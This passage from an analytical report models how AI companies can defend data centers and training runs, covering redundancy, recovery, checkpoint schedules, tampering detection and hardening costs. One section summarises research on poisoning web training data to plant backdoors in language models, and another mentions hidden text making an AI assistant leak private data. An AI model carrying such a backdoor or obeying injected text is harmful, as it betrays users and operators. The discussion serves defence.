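The table assumes that whether one site fails doesn't affect the chance that the others fail. But two campuses that run the same control software may both be disabled through the same flaw, and two that share a power grid may lose power at the same time.

Suppose that in some fraction of attacks a shared weakness decides the outcome at every site, so that either all the sites fall or none does. In those attacks, the chance of losing every site equals the chance of losing one. In the lottery example, three sites are still best only if such attacks make up less than 26% of the total. Between 26% and 72%, two sites are best. Above 72%, it is best to build one site and spend the rest of the budget protecting it, because spares take money from protection and add almost nothing.

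An owner can reduce the shared fraction by running different software at each site, buying from different suppliers or choosing sites far apart. Each of these makes operations less efficient. An identical second site is cheaper to run because it has so much in common with the first, which also makes it a worse spare.

An unprotected spare also depends on secrecy. *Intelligence and impact contests in systems with redundancy* extends the model to an attacker that spends part of its budget on finding out which sites are real and which are protected. If the attacker succeeds, it ignores the decoys and destroys the unprotected sites with negligible effort. A spare campus with chillers on the roof is hard to keep secret, so its cost should include protection.

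### What faster recovery is worth

Recovery changes what each side has at stake at a site, but not who wins the contest there. In the single-target lottery contest with ρ = 0.1, the owner spends $8.30 on protection for every $100 at stake and expects to lose another $9.10 to successful attacks, for a total of $17.40.

Suppose a stock of spare parts halves the length of any outage. If the attacker wants to delay the owner's work, both sides' stakes fall by half. The value ratio doesn't change, so the target still survives 91% of the time, but both sides spend half as much. The owner's total cost falls to $8.70, and the spare parts are worth buying if they cost less than the $8.70 they save.

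An attacker that wants publicity or revenge may not care how long the outage lasts. Spare parts then lower only the owner's stake, so ρ doubles to 0.2 and the owner has less reason to protect the target. The target survives 83% of the time, the owner's total is $15.30, and the spare parts save only $2.10. Fast recovery is therefore worth much more against a rival trying to win a race than against an attacker seeking publicity or revenge.

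Majumdar and Chavan (2026), in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, reach a related result for a different kind of damage, caused by flaws in AI systems, such as text hidden in a document that makes an AI assistant disclose private data. In their Stackelberg model, the owner commits first to how much to spend on finding flaws and how much on repairing them after an attack. The attacker sees this and then decides how hard to search.

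Whoever finds the flaw first wins. The attacker's chance is its search rate divided by the sum of both sides' rates, which is the lottery formula with speeds in place of dollars. If the attacker wins, the damage grows until the owner repairs the flaw. Attacking stops being worthwhile once

discovery rate × repair rate ≥ attacker's gain per day × search speed per unit of effort / cost per unit of effort

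Because the left side is a product, doubling the repair rate deters an attacker as much as doubling the discovery rate does, and the cheapest mix depends on what each costs. Full deterrence may still cost more than it saves. In that case the owner may do best to fund only one of the two, fund both at a level that leaves some attacks profitable, or fund neither.

In one of the paper's numerical examples, attacks are cheap and the discovery and repair rates both start at 1. An owner who can pay only for discovery raises that rate to 2.78. The attacker still gets in 58% of the time, and the expected time under compromise is 0.58 units. An owner who can pay for both chooses a discovery rate of 1.21 and a repair rate of 2.30. The attacker gets in just as often, because the product of the two rates is the same, but the expected time under compromise falls to 0.25 units. Faster repair lets this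 owner spend less on discovery. If attacks cost half as much, this owner puts all the extra money into repair, for a total cost of 4.10, compared with 6.57 for an owner who can pay only for discovery.

These numbers are illustrative, and Majumdar and Chavan didn't fit them to real attacks. Repair times also vary, since a software patch may take hours while a transformer takes a year. But in this example, a security team that reports only the number of successful attacks would miss the whole benefit of faster repair.

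### A lower peak or a faster return to normal

After a partial outage, an owner may have to choose between a smaller peak loss and a faster recovery. Helfrich and Grass (2026), in *A Defender-Attacker-Defender Model for Optimizing the Resilience of Hospital Networks to Cyberattacks*, studied this choice using data on 62 hospitals in the German state of Baden-Württemberg. In their model, health authorities prepare, and then an attacker launches the most damaging cyberattack its resources allow. The attack disables systems for two weeks, and the authorities reschedule treatment as well as they can.

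The authorities can spend their budget on three things. IT controls make the attack harder. Backup capacity, such as old but working equipment, lets a hospital treat more patients for a while. Cooperation agreements let hospitals take over one another's work. The best plan put 72% of the budget into cooperation, 27% into backups and 1% into IT controls. Even with this plan, the backlog took 76 days to clear.

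A smaller version with four hospitals compares the measures directly. The percentages are relative to no preparation.

| Preparation | Total delay | Peak delay | Days until the backlog clears |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 100% | 100% | 102 |
| IT controls only | 87% | 79% | 102 |
| Cooperation only | 93% | 99% | 81 |
| Backups only | 40% | 55% | 81 |
| Cooperation and backups | 37% | 61% | 54 |
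| All three | 15% | 32% | 46 |

Helfrich and Grass credit backups with lowering the peak and cooperation with speeding up recovery. The table supports the first claim better than the second, since backups alone clear the backlog as quickly as cooperation alone. Cooperation helps most when the other hospitals have backup capacity to share. Adding cooperation to backups shortens recovery from 81 days to 54 but raises the peak slightly.

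The same conflict appeared when Helfrich and Grass varied the weight of each goal in the model. Plans that lowered the peak lengthened the recovery, and vice versa, while total delay hardly changed. An owner whose losses grow in proportion to the work delayed can therefore ignore the conflict and minimize total delay. A payment service would care more about the peak, because people need money every day. A company in the middle of a training run might accept several days with no capacity if it could return to full capacity sooner.

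The 1% for IT controls is weak evidence against protection. It depends on the prices and options in the model, and much of the hospitals' network data is artificial. In the four-hospital version, adding controls to the other two measures cut total delay from 37% to 15%, so a small amount of protection may still be very useful.

### When a country pools its computers

A government has recovery options that no single company has. A simulation of military strikes on American and Chinese computing gives a rough idea of how much they matter. It asks how long strikes would delay a country from building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Its main inputs are:

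- how much computing the training of such a system would take;
- how fast each country's computing grows, with China at about 9% of the world total when the strikes begin;
- how fast software improves, which depends on the computing available for research and lowers the amount that training requires;
- what share of the computing the strikes destroy.

The lightest strikes hit either the largest data centers or the chip factories, and medium strikes hit both. In the heaviest scenario, the attacker destroys 90% of existing computing capacity and then 90% of the new capacity that comes online each month.

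Destroying even 90% of a country's computing once causes little delay if the chip factories survive, because new chips soon replace the old ones. Strikes on chip factories can cause almost ten times as much delay, but they have to come before the defender has installed most of the chips it needs. Across the scenarios, strikes delay a determined state by roughly one to five years, but by no more than three if they come in the last year before superintelligence.

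The state can also pool the computing power that survives an attack. In the simulation, the government gives nine tenths of it to the leading AI company, which stops serving customers and uses it all for research. This nearly cancels the effect of the medium strikes. After the lightest strikes, the company can end up further ahead than if nobody had attacked.

The result depends heavily on how fast computing capacity grows, as a simpler calculation shows. Suppose a country's capacity triples every year, an attacker destroys 90% of it today, and new chips keep arriving on the original schedule. The country reaches the level it had planned for next year three months late. The delay is about six months if capacity doubles every year, and two years if it grows by 30% a year.

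A strike might slow that growth, since investors and insurers may not want to back sites that could be attacked next. The simulation assumes that the government makes up the shortfall and that software keeps improving quickly on the surviving hardware. If either assumption fails, the delay could be much longer than five years. The attacks would also be hard to carry out, because hitting the largest data centers would mean destroying a few dozen sites in a nuclear-armed country, though there are far fewer advanced chip factories, about ten at most.

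Pooling helps an individual company less than it helps the country. The government may give the company's surviving computers to a competitor, and an attack that sets the country back three months may leave a company without its only large campus. It is also hard to tell from these results how much the attacker stands to gain. Delaying a rival by a year or two may seem too small a gain to risk a war over, unless the attacker fears falling behind permanently.

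### German aircraft factories

The Second World War tested dispersal and repair in practice. In February 1944 Allied bombers hit most of Germany's main aircraft plants. According to the United States Strategic Bombing Survey, an official postwar study, the German air force accepted more aircraft in March than it had in January. It accepted 39,807 in all of 1944, up from 15,596 in 1942.

German companies had moved production into many smaller plants, and machine tools often survived when the buildings around them burned, as Yandex's supercomputers did. The totals slightly overstate the recovery, because Germany was switching to smaller fighters, which take less work to build. It also had unused factory capacity, so some of the increase would have come without dispersal.

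Dispersal made production depend more on railways, which the Allies also bombed, and it did not protect the fuel supply. Synthetic fuel came from a few large plants that Germany could not easily disperse. According to the Survey, their monthly output of aviation gasoline fell from 175,000 tons in April 1944 to 5,000 in September. Germany had thousands of new aircraft but too little fuel to fly them or train pilots. An AI company that spreads its chips over ten sites but buys every transformer from one factory could end up in a similar position.

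### A rule for each part

An owner rarely knows the chance of losing a part, but it can work out how high the chance would have to be for a spare or a faster repair to pay:

break-even chance per year = yearly cost of the measure / (outage cost per day × days saved)

If the owner believes the real chance is higher, the measure is worth buying. The next table applies this to Larkfield, using the replacement times from its inventory. The yearly costs are invented, except for that of the idle building, which is based on the same Epoch AI estimate as in the inventory.

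| Part | Measure | Yearly cost | Saved per loss | Break-even chance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shared substation | Stored spare equipment, cutting the outage from 12 months to 1 | $20 million | $3.1 billion | 0.6% |
| Control software | Practiced reinstallation, cutting the outage from 14 days to 2 | $1 million | $112 million | 0.9% |
| Network between buildings | Spare parts, cutting the outage from 14 days to 2 | $1 million | $84 million | 1.2% |
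| One building | An idle fifth building | $850 million | $1.7 billion | 50% |

When an outage is expensive and replacement is slow, as with the substation, the owner should look first for a spare that costs little compared with the outage. The owner should store the spare away from the original and shouldn't rely on a promise of quick delivery.

When a spare costs about as much as the original, as with the building, protection is usually the better choice. Spending $10 million a year to protect a building is worthwhile if it lowers the yearly chance of loss by 0.6 percentage points. Building D is a cheaper spare because the value of the experiments it runs offsets its cost.

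When replacement takes days, as with software, the owner should pay for recovery practice and tested backups, and add protection only where it is cheap. The owner can wait for the repair if a day's outage costs little, as with Larkfield's outside network links.

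## Keep a training run correct and able to restart

The owner of a training run needs both availability, which means the run can continue or restart, and integrity, which means nobody has tampered with the result. Spare equipment would get Larkfield running again after an attack on its substation, but it wouldn't help if a rival had secretly altered the model during training.

Availability resembles a best-shot defense, because the run can continue if one good checkpoint survives, along with enough working chips to load it. Integrity resembles a weakest-link defense, because a single bad input through the data, code, hardware or staff can corrupt the run.

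Adding a spare site makes a training run less likely to be stopped but can make it more likely to be corrupted. Suppose a rival has a 10% chance of knocking out any one site and a separate 10% chance of tampering with its work unnoticed, and that attacks on different sites succeed or fail independently. If the owner adds a second site that could do all the work alone, the chance of losing every site falls from 10% to 1%. But if the run combines results from both sites, the chance that tampered work enters the run rises from 10% to 19%.

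### How often to save

Most large training runs are synchronous. In each step, every chip processes its own share of the data and calculates how the model's internal numbers should change. All the chips must finish and combine these changes, called gradients, before any can start the next step. A failure in a single chip, network card or cable therefore stalls the whole run, as Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2025) explain in *SHIFT*.

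A large run has so many parts that failures are routine. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that hardware failed about every 2.78 hours when Meta trained on 16,000 chips. After a failure, every chip normally goes back to the last checkpoint, and the run repeats the work it had done since then.

Frequent checkpoints limit this loss, but saving takes time too. Let C be the time to save a checkpoint, M the average time between failures and t the time between checkpoints.

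1. Saving takes up a share C/t of the run.
2. A failure comes, on average, halfway between two checkpoints and destroys t/2 of work. Failures therefore waste a share t/(2M).
3. The sum C/t + t/(2M) is smallest when the two shares are equal, which gives t = √(2CM).

This is called Young's interval. If saving takes one minute and the run fails every three hours, the best interval is √(2 × 1 × 180), or about 19 minutes. The run then loses 10.5% of its time to saving and repeated work, plus restart time. Saving every hour would raise the loss to 18%, and every five minutes to 21%.

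The smallest possible loss is √(2C/M), so making checkpoints faster helps as much as making failures rarer by the same factor. Wan and colleagues measured a 13-second pause per checkpoint with a common method on 16,384 chips. Their own method, which copies the model's state to other machines while training continues, cut the pause to 0.02 seconds. With a failure every 2.78 hours, the shorter pause reduces the best interval between checkpoints from 8.5 minutes to 20 seconds and the loss from 5% to 0.2%.

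### Recovering at scale

Once saving takes almost no time, restarting becomes the main source of lost time. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports that Meta's runs at that scale fail about every 18 minutes and that a full restart takes about 10 minutes. That leaves only 44% of the time for training, and even this figure is too high because it leaves out repeated work. *PHOENIX* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2026) calculates that a run of this size with a checkpoint every 100 steps would repeat nearly 17 minutes of work after an average failure.

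Engineers have found several ways to avoid a full restart. ByteDance's ByteRobust removes suspect machines without waiting for an exact diagnosis and replaces them with standby machines that have already passed their tests. Meta's system divides the run into groups of thousands of chips, each group with its own copy of the model, so that only the group with the fault has to restart. PHOENIX copies part of each machine's state to a neighbor at every step and swaps in a spare machine when one fails. *Leto* (Kim, Kim and Kim, 2026) keeps the model's state in memory outside the training program, so that a replacement program on the same machine can pick it up after a crash.

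| System | Scale | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ByteRobust | 9,600 chips, three months | Up to 97% of time productive |
| Meta's system | 98,000 chips | Stall per failure down from 10 minutes to 3; productive time up from 44% to 80% |
| PHOENIX | 512 chips | New machine working in about 40 seconds; no noticeable slowdown between failures |
| Leto | 72 chips | Recovery 3.6 to 6.5 times as fast as the best alternatives; up to 13.7 points more productive time |

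The ByteDance result is the strongest evidence here because it comes from months of real production. Kim and colleagues also simulated Leto on 131,072 chips with a failure every 10 minutes, and at least 95% of the time was productive. But that simulation assumed that the hardware was still usable after every failure. When it was never usable, Leto did slightly worse than the best alternative, so it would be useful after a software crash but not after a fire.

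### Training across distant sites

A run on a single campus still stops if the campus loses power. Spreading the run over several regions would avoid this, and companies have other reasons to do it. Shilov (2026), in *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters*, reports that clusters with 100,000 or more accelerators are outgrowing single data centers.

The links between distant sites are much slower than those inside a data center, so combining gradients at every step would leave most chips idle. DiLoCo, a method from Google DeepMind, has each site train its own copy of the model for many steps before the sites exchange their changes. In the original version, one slow or broken site could still hold up the rest.

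Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026) removed this delay in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*. A central synchronizer merges changes from whichever groups of chips have reported, and a group that drops out catches up when it returns. They simulated 1.2 million chips that each fail once a year, or one failure about every 26 seconds. With eight groups, 88% of the computing time went to useful work, compared with 58% for a conventional run that can shrink to leave out failed chips. Models trained this way, with up to 9 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), scored about as well as conventionally trained ones.

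Ordinary long-distance links can be enough for real training runs. Google DeepMind (2026) used the method to train a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second. Import AI (2025) describes a group that trained a 107-billion-parameter model over links of only 1 gigabit per second.

The overhead depends on how often the sites exchange changes. In *Cross-Facility LLM Pre-training on HPC* (2026), which used a small 0.6-billion-parameter model, an exchange took about a minute and a half however long the sites had trained since the last one. Training took up 95% of the time with 1,000 steps between exchanges, but would take up only about half with 50. Exchanging changes less often saves time but lets the copies drift apart, which can make the model worse. Nobody outside the leading companies knows the exact overhead at their scale. *Detection of dark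 compute via grid-side power monitoring* (2026) estimates that it is trivial unless a run has many sites, little memory and slow links.

If an attacker destroyed one of four equal sites in different regions, the run would lose about a quarter of its speed but wouldn't have to stop. Meta's groups offer less protection against an air campaign because they are in neighboring buildings. The synchronizer adds a part that every site depends on, but it runs on ordinary processors and should be cheap to duplicate. Douillard and colleagues simulated scattered chip failures, so an owner can't tell from their results how well a run would cope with losing a whole region for a year.

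### When failures aren't accidents

Protection against accidents relies on machines failing independently. ByteDance keeps four standby machines for a job that uses 1,024, enough to cover 99% of cases if failures are independent. But a single broken network switch can disable 32 machines at once, and an attack on a building could disable all of them.

Xie and colleagues calculate the chance that a run loses part of its state because a machine and its backup fail in the same step. If failures are independent, the chance is about 1 in 80,000 over a run of 100,000 steps. If racks or switches fail as units, it could be as high as 13% even with the copies in different racks. A second backup lowers that to about 1 in 80,000. All these figures come from multiplying small probabilities together, but an opponent who knows where the copies are can attack them at the same moment. A third copy is therefore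 much more useful in another region than in another rack.

An attacker can also choose when to strike. Young's formula assumes that a failure destroys half an interval of work on average, but an attacker who knew the schedule could strike just before each save and destroy all of it. The total loss would then be C/t + t/M, and the best interval would fall to √(CM), or 13 minutes in the earlier example. The run would lose 15% of its time instead of 10.5%. Keeping the schedule secret is easier than saving more often. The attacker's timing adds only a few minutes of lost work per attack, which hardly matters if the same attack leaves the campus without power for a year.

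Quiet tampering is more dangerous because nobody knows to restart the run. Chips sometimes miscalculate without reporting an error, and these accidents give an idea of how hard tampering would be to find, although nobody is trying to hide them. Wan and colleagues note that one corrupted gradient can spread to the whole model in a single update. ByteDance took an average of 93 seconds to deal with a common type of reported chip error, but 71 minutes when the model's numbers turned into nonsense. At Meta, engineers traced 37 such interruptions to seven machines, and each investigation took between several hours and several days. In one case the fault had affected 32 of the model's 2 trillion parameters. PHOENIX doesn't handle these errors, and its frequent copies would preserve any corruption in the model.

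### How far back checkpoints should reach

After an accident, the newest checkpoint is the best one to restart from. If tampering went unnoticed for a month, every checkpoint from that month is suspect, and a company that keeps only the last ten daily checkpoints would have to restart the run from the beginning.

*Optimal Backup Strategies Against Cyber Attacks* (Bar-On, Dinur and colleagues, 2017) models an attacker who secretly infects a computer and reveals the attack later. The infection ruins any backup device that connects to the computer before the reveal. The defender has k devices and can find out when the infection began only after the reveal. The worst case is an infection just before a backup, because the defender then has to go back to the previous one. A good schedule therefore keeps the longest gap between surviving backups as short as possible at all times.

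Ideally, k backups of a run that has lasted T days would be T/k days apart. The defender can't keep them evenly spaced, because each new backup must overwrite an old one, which leaves a larger gap where the old one was. A simple plan is to overwrite every second backup, doubling the spacing as the run gets longer. The longest gap is then never more than twice the ideal. The best schedules keep it to c · T/k, where c rises toward ln 4, or about 1.39, as k grows. For a run that has lasted 90 days, the table uses the best schedules that Bar-On and colleagues found.

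| Backups kept | c | Longest gap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 1.15 | 34 days |
| 5 | 1.23 | 22 days |
| 10 | 1.33 | 12 days |
| 14 | 1.36 | 9 days |

Larkfield's run uses about $7 million of computing a day. If tampering began on day 60 and the owner discovered it on day 90, repeating the last 30 days would cost $210 million even with a perfectly timed backup. With ten well-spaced backups, the owner would have to repeat at most 42 days, which would cost up to $294 million. With only the last ten daily checkpoints, it would have to repeat all 90 days, which would cost $630 million.

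These schedules assume that tampering could go unnoticed for the whole run. If regular checks were certain to reveal it within 30 days, the owner could instead keep the same ten backups about three and a third days apart. One would always be at least 30 days old, and the maximum extra loss would fall from 12 days to three and a third.

An AI company may not need to ration backups so strictly. A checkpoint often takes up terabytes, but storage is probably cheap compared with $7 million of computing a day, so the owner could keep every daily checkpoint. It matters more that the training system can't alter or delete the old ones. The schedules are useful when such isolated storage is scarce. The model also assumes that an investigation will reveal when the tampering began, which may be too optimistic for AI training. If the owner can't tell when it began, the safe choice is to restart from an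 even older checkpoint.

### Poisoned data and tampered supplies

Going back to an old checkpoint doesn't help if the problem is in the training data, because the run will read the same data again. The owner also needs old versions of the data and code, with a record of who changed what.

AI companies collect much of their training data from the web, where anyone can publish. An attacker might plant documents that give a model a backdoor, a hidden behavior that appears only under conditions the attacker chose. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), 250 poisoned documents had a similar effect on models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, even though the largest trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest.

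A larger dataset favors the attacker, because planting 250 documents costs about the same while checking every document costs more. Suppose ρ = 0.1 in the lottery contest, so the defender is safe 91% of the time. If the dataset becomes 20 times as large and each dollar of checking becomes a twentieth as effective, the contest is the same as one with ρ = 2, and the defender is safe only 33% of the time.

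That example is probably too pessimistic, because automatic filters can screen documents using few resources and focus on unusual ones. The experiments also placed the documents directly in the training data, while a real attacker would have to get them past the filters. The largest model tested was also far smaller than Meta's 2-trillion-parameter model.

Fine-tuning, the extra training that shapes how a model responds, may not remove a backdoor planted earlier. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) describes earlier studies in which behavior planted through a small fraction of the initial training data survived later rounds of fine-tuning. Planting a backdoor during fine-tuning usually requires access to the company's own systems or data, so guarding against insiders is more useful at that stage than screening web data.

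A saboteur could also reach a training run through its software and chip suppliers. Buying from two suppliers protects the owner against a missed delivery, but if the run uses products from both, either could introduce a fault. The training code also keeps changing, so a security review at the start of a run would soon be out of date. Over three months, ByteDance's engineers stopped jobs 9,582 times to adjust code or data.

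### What checks cost

AI companies publish little about the resources needed to screen data, but their hardware checks give some idea of how hard it is. Wan and colleagues found that Nvidia's diagnostic tool caught only 70% of silent miscalculations. ByteDance added tests that repeat the same calculation on different machines and compare the answers, which worked better but used a lot of computing time. Diagnostic tools can also cause faults. In one case, the Nvidia tool removed a setting and slowed training.

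Repeating a random sample of a run's calculations costs less than repeating all of them and is likely to catch sustained tampering, though it would probably miss a single well-placed change. Suppose Larkfield's owner reruns 1% of the calculations on separate machines, at a cost of about $70,000 a day. The owner would have a 1% chance of catching an attacker who altered one calculation, a 63% chance if the attacker altered 100, and a 95% chance if the attacker altered 300.

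The comparison works only if an honest rerun gives exactly the same answer. Meta has to turn off some speed improvements to achieve this, so the real cost would be somewhat higher. Training across distant sites makes exact reruns harder still, because the result depends on the order in which changes arrive. Douillard and colleagues record that order so they can replay the run exactly.

Redundancy protects a run's correctness as well as its availability if two sites do the same work and compare answers. An attacker then has to tamper with both sites in the same way, whereas tampering with one is enough if the sites only pool their work. Comparing answers won't reveal poisoned data or tampered software that both sites use. To protect data and code, the owner can require a second person to approve every change, so that an attacker has to recruit or deceive two people.

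## Estimate how much data center hardening a contest supports

Having a second person approve every code change costs little compared with a training run, but walls, bunkers and air defenses cost far more. Their prices and owners' current spending provide a rough check on the budgets that the contest models recommend.

### What hardening costs

Physical security accounts for 5% or less of the cost of building many data centers, and sometimes less than 1% when large companies build at scale, according to Dunton's *Securing Data Centers* (2025), a white paper from the Security Industry Association. An older rule of thumb was 1–1.5%. The association's members sell security equipment, so they have an interest in calling these budgets too small. But the paper describes specific problems. Some fences and alarms aren't working when the data center opens, and contractors substitute cheaper parts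 that don't work with the rest of the system. An owner may get less protection than the budget suggests.

Most of this money goes on fences, cameras and locks. In *Data centers are caught in the crossfire of the Iran war*, Jones (2026) quotes John Bekisz, a security consultant, as saying that protection against missiles "has not been the top priority". In the same article, Larry Hall, who owns a company that sells bunkers, puts the cost of an underground data center in the United States at more than $2,000 per square foot, about twice the cost of building above ground. A concrete shelter the size of a Manhattan block might cost $200 million, not including power, cooling and computers. Hall expects underground construction to take more than three years, compared with one and a half to three years above ground.

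If each of Larkfield's four buildings is as large as that shelter, burying all four would add about $400 million, which is what the campus's computing costs in six weeks. Opening a year late would probably matter more to an AI company than the added construction cost, because the company would go without computing that costs $3.4 billion a year, although it could save some of that by buying the chips later.

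*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) is much more pessimistic. It estimates, without showing a calculation, that putting the largest AI data centers deep underground would take three to five times as long as ordinary construction and push a project's total cost into the hundreds of billions of dollars. Hall was pricing much smaller sites, and most of his clients want even less space than a city block, so neither estimate is a reliable price for a large training campus.

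### Two governments respond

The United Arab Emirates is reportedly redesigning a 5-gigawatt AI campus, one of the largest planned outside the United States. Six people described the changes to Reuters (*UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*, The Straits Times, 2026). The project will probably become a network of data centers across the country instead of filling ten square miles in Abu Dhabi. Officials are considering building some of them underground and the most sensitive ones inside mountains. They are also adding missile and drone interceptors and jamming equipment, and will probably add blast-resistant concrete and backup power and cooling.

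The first phase, a $30 billion, 1-gigawatt cluster, should go ahead with some extra protection. G42, the Emirati company leading the project, said work was progressing as planned and that it continuously reviewed the details. Reuters couldn't find out how the changes would affect costs or timing, so the most ambitious known plan to harden AI data centers against a state has no public cost estimate.

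Some of the measures work against each other. An air defense battery protects only what is near it, so a country that spreads out its data centers needs more batteries.

Russia has pressured owners instead. A decree that Vladimir Putin signed in late August 2026 lets the government temporarily take over critical infrastructure if the operator fails to protect it adequately, including against drones. Antoniuk cites Russian media reports that the rules also affect data centers, especially those serving government agencies, banks and major service providers. The head of one hosting company expected a significant rise in capital spending, which customers would eventually pay for. But in a leaked document, the oil company Rosneft acknowledged that defenses such as nets and smoke screens could not guarantee a site's safety from explosions or debris.

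In the contest model, the threat of a takeover raises the owner's stake. Suppose disruption is worth 10 to the attacker and the owner would lose only 10, because its customers bear the other losses. In the lottery contest with simultaneous choices, the owner spends 2.5 and the target survives half the time. If the decree made the owner act as though it had 100 at stake, the owner would spend 8.3 and the target would survive 91% of the time. The strikes on Yandex came only six weeks after the decree, too soon to test whether the decree works.

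Governments can also pay for part of the defense. Jones cites Jesse Marks, who argues that Gulf states should protect data centers the way they already protect oil refineries and desalination plants.

### When the attacker sees the defenses first

The attacker can often see a wall or an air defense battery before deciding whether to attack, which changes the solution to the lottery contest.

1. For any defense d, the attacker's best reply is a = √(v_A · d) − d, or nothing if d is at least v_A.
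2. Given that reply, the target survives with probability √(d/v_A).
3. The defender therefore maximizes v_D · √(d/v_A) − d. The last dollar just pays for itself at d = v_D²/(4v_A).
4. If v_D is at least 2v_A, the amount in step 3 is at least v_A. But v_A is already enough to keep the attacker out, so the defender spends exactly v_A.

The next table compares this with simultaneous choice. Spending is a share of v_D.

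| ρ | Simultaneous: spends / survives | Defender first: spends / survives |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 8.3% / 91% | 10% / 100% |
| 0.5 | 22% / 67% | 50% / 100% |
| 1 | 25% / 50% | 25% / 50% |
| 2 | 22% / 33% | 12.5% / 25% |

At ρ = 0.1, spending another 1.7% of v_D stops the attack and raises the defender's expected gain from 83% of v_D to 90%. The ceiling of one quarter of v_D no longer applies, because visible spending can now change what the attacker does. An owner who values a site exactly twice as much as the attacker does should spend half of v_D.

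This version also explains why most data centers never suffer an attack, which the simultaneous version can't do. But how well deterrence works depends on how accurately the owner estimates v_A. Suppose v_D is 100 and v_A is 10. An owner who estimates v_A correctly spends 10 and gains 90. An owner who thinks v_A is 5 spends 5, suffers an attack and keeps the target 71% of the time, for an expected gain of 66. An owner who thinks v_A is 20 spends 20 and gains 80. Overestimating v_A therefore loses the owner less than underestimating it, at least when the attacker has much less at stake.

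The solution also assumes that the defenses are complete before the attacker moves. A bunker takes years to build, and Hendrycks and colleagues point out that a rival could sabotage it during construction. Attackers may not be perfectly rational either, and the students in the laboratory contests often attacked when they would have done better not to.

*Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (Ebel and Mitra, 2022) finds a similar pattern with a different formula. In its model, the attacker makes repeated attempts, each with the same chance of success, and needs only one to succeed. In one example, success is worth 10 to the attacker and costs the defender 10, and each attempt costs the attacker 1. An attempt has a 75% chance of success if the defender spends nothing, and spending z on defense divides that chance by 1 + z.

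| Defender spends | Attempts | Chance of a breach | Defender's expected total cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1.9 | 93% | 9.3 |
| 1.74 | 3.6 | 69% | 8.6 |
| 2.15 | 3.7 | 63% | 8.5 |
| 6.88 | 0 | 0% | 6.9 |

A moderate defense nearly doubles the number of attempts, because the attacker tries more often to make up for its lower chance of success. Attempts fall as the owner's spending rises above 2.15, and they stop at 6.88, which Ebel and Mitra call the price of deterrence. An owner who expected exactly one attempt regardless of its spending would choose 1.74, which is about a quarter of the best amount and provokes close to the maximum number of attempts.

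Ebel and Mitra's defender does best by paying for full deterrence, spending a smaller amount or spending nothing, depending on how vulnerable the system is at the start. A small change in that vulnerability can move the best budget from one of these to another. Near the point where the best budget changes, a compromise between the two budgets may not be nearly as good as the better one.

### What a 5% budget implies

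We can also solve for the value ratio ρ that would justify owners' current budgets. In the lottery contest with one target and simultaneous choices, the defender spends 5% of v_D when ρ/(1 + ρ)² = 0.05, so ρ is about 0.06. The target then survives 95% of the time. A 1% budget corresponds to a ρ of about 0.01.

The equation has a second solution, at a ρ of about 18, where the defender spends little because it will probably lose anyway. A small budget can therefore mean that a site is fairly safe or that it is nearly hopeless. The ρ that fits a 5% budget also depends on how decisive the contest is. It is 0.016 when m = 0.5 and 0.1 in the auction contest.

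None of these numbers is a real estimate of ρ, because build cost is not the value at stake. Dunton's breakdown of a build budget covers land, the building, power and cooling, but not computers. If the items it covers make up a third of the $30 billion for the first phase of the UAE campus, security at 5% of their cost would come to $500 million. At Epoch AI's estimate of $8.5 billion a year for a one-gigawatt site, that is 5.9% of the value of the computing lost in a one-year outage and 2.9% in a two-year outage. These shares fit ρ values of 0.07 and 0.03, respectively.

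The budgets are also meant to stop intruders rather than states. An owner who spends 5% to stop intruders may have spent almost nothing to stop missiles, so we can infer little from the figure about how much a state would gain from an attack. Owners may not even have considered an attacker's stake when they chose the 5%. Dunton reports that designers often copy old specifications and that companies cut security late in a project to save money.

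### Cheaper attacks and more parts

If each attacking dollar is as effective as e defending dollars, deterring the attacker costs e · v_A instead of v_A. If the system has n parts that must all hold, deterrence costs n · v_A, because the attacker needs to succeed at only one part and the defender therefore has to make an attack unprofitable at every part. Deterring attacks on all n parts is the defender's best plan as long as v_D is at least (n + 1) · v_A. The table starts from ρ = 0.1.

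| Case | Simultaneous: spends / survives | Defender first: spends / survives |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One target, equally effective dollars | 8.3% / 91% | 10% / 100% |
| Attacking dollars 4 times as effective | 20% / 71% | 40% / 100% |
| Attacking dollars 10 times as effective | 25% / 50% | 25% / 50% |
| Five parts that must all hold | 28% / 62% | 50% / 100% |

The value of e depends on what it would cost to cancel out an attack, so the price of the weapon alone doesn't determine it. The $2 billion site in Harris and Harris's report is worth more than 100,000 times the estimated cost of the attack, which is under $20,000, but that ratio isn't e. If $200,000 of extra protection were enough to cancel out the attack, e would be about 10.

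Total spending doesn't show whether attack or defense has the advantage either. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) notes that some people take high spending on defense as a sign that attack has the advantage, although attacks can be expensive too and cost estimates vary widely.

The attacker may also have a fixed cost that doesn't depend on the size of the attack, such as training a team or suffering retaliation. If this cost is F, the defender needs to spend only (√v_A − √F)² to keep the attacker out. If F is a quarter of v_A, the required spending falls by three quarters, to 2.5% of v_D at ρ = 0.1. This may be why an owner far from any war needs only a small budget even when a rival state would gain a lot from an attack. But the same budget could quickly become inadequate if a war started, since a state already at war has less to fear from retaliation.

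AI is lowering the cost of some attacks. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (Murphy and Stone, 2025) argues that a shortage of skilled people has limited the number of cyberattacks, and that many firms spend little on security because they don't expect to be attacked. In one British survey, only 32% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks. As AI replaces skilled labor, attacking these firms becomes worthwhile. A leading AI company probably has better security than they do, but the contractor who maintains its cooling system may not.

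### When both sides spend more

In the lottery contest, doubling both sides' budgets leaves the odds unchanged. *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) shows that this isn't true of every kind of attack.

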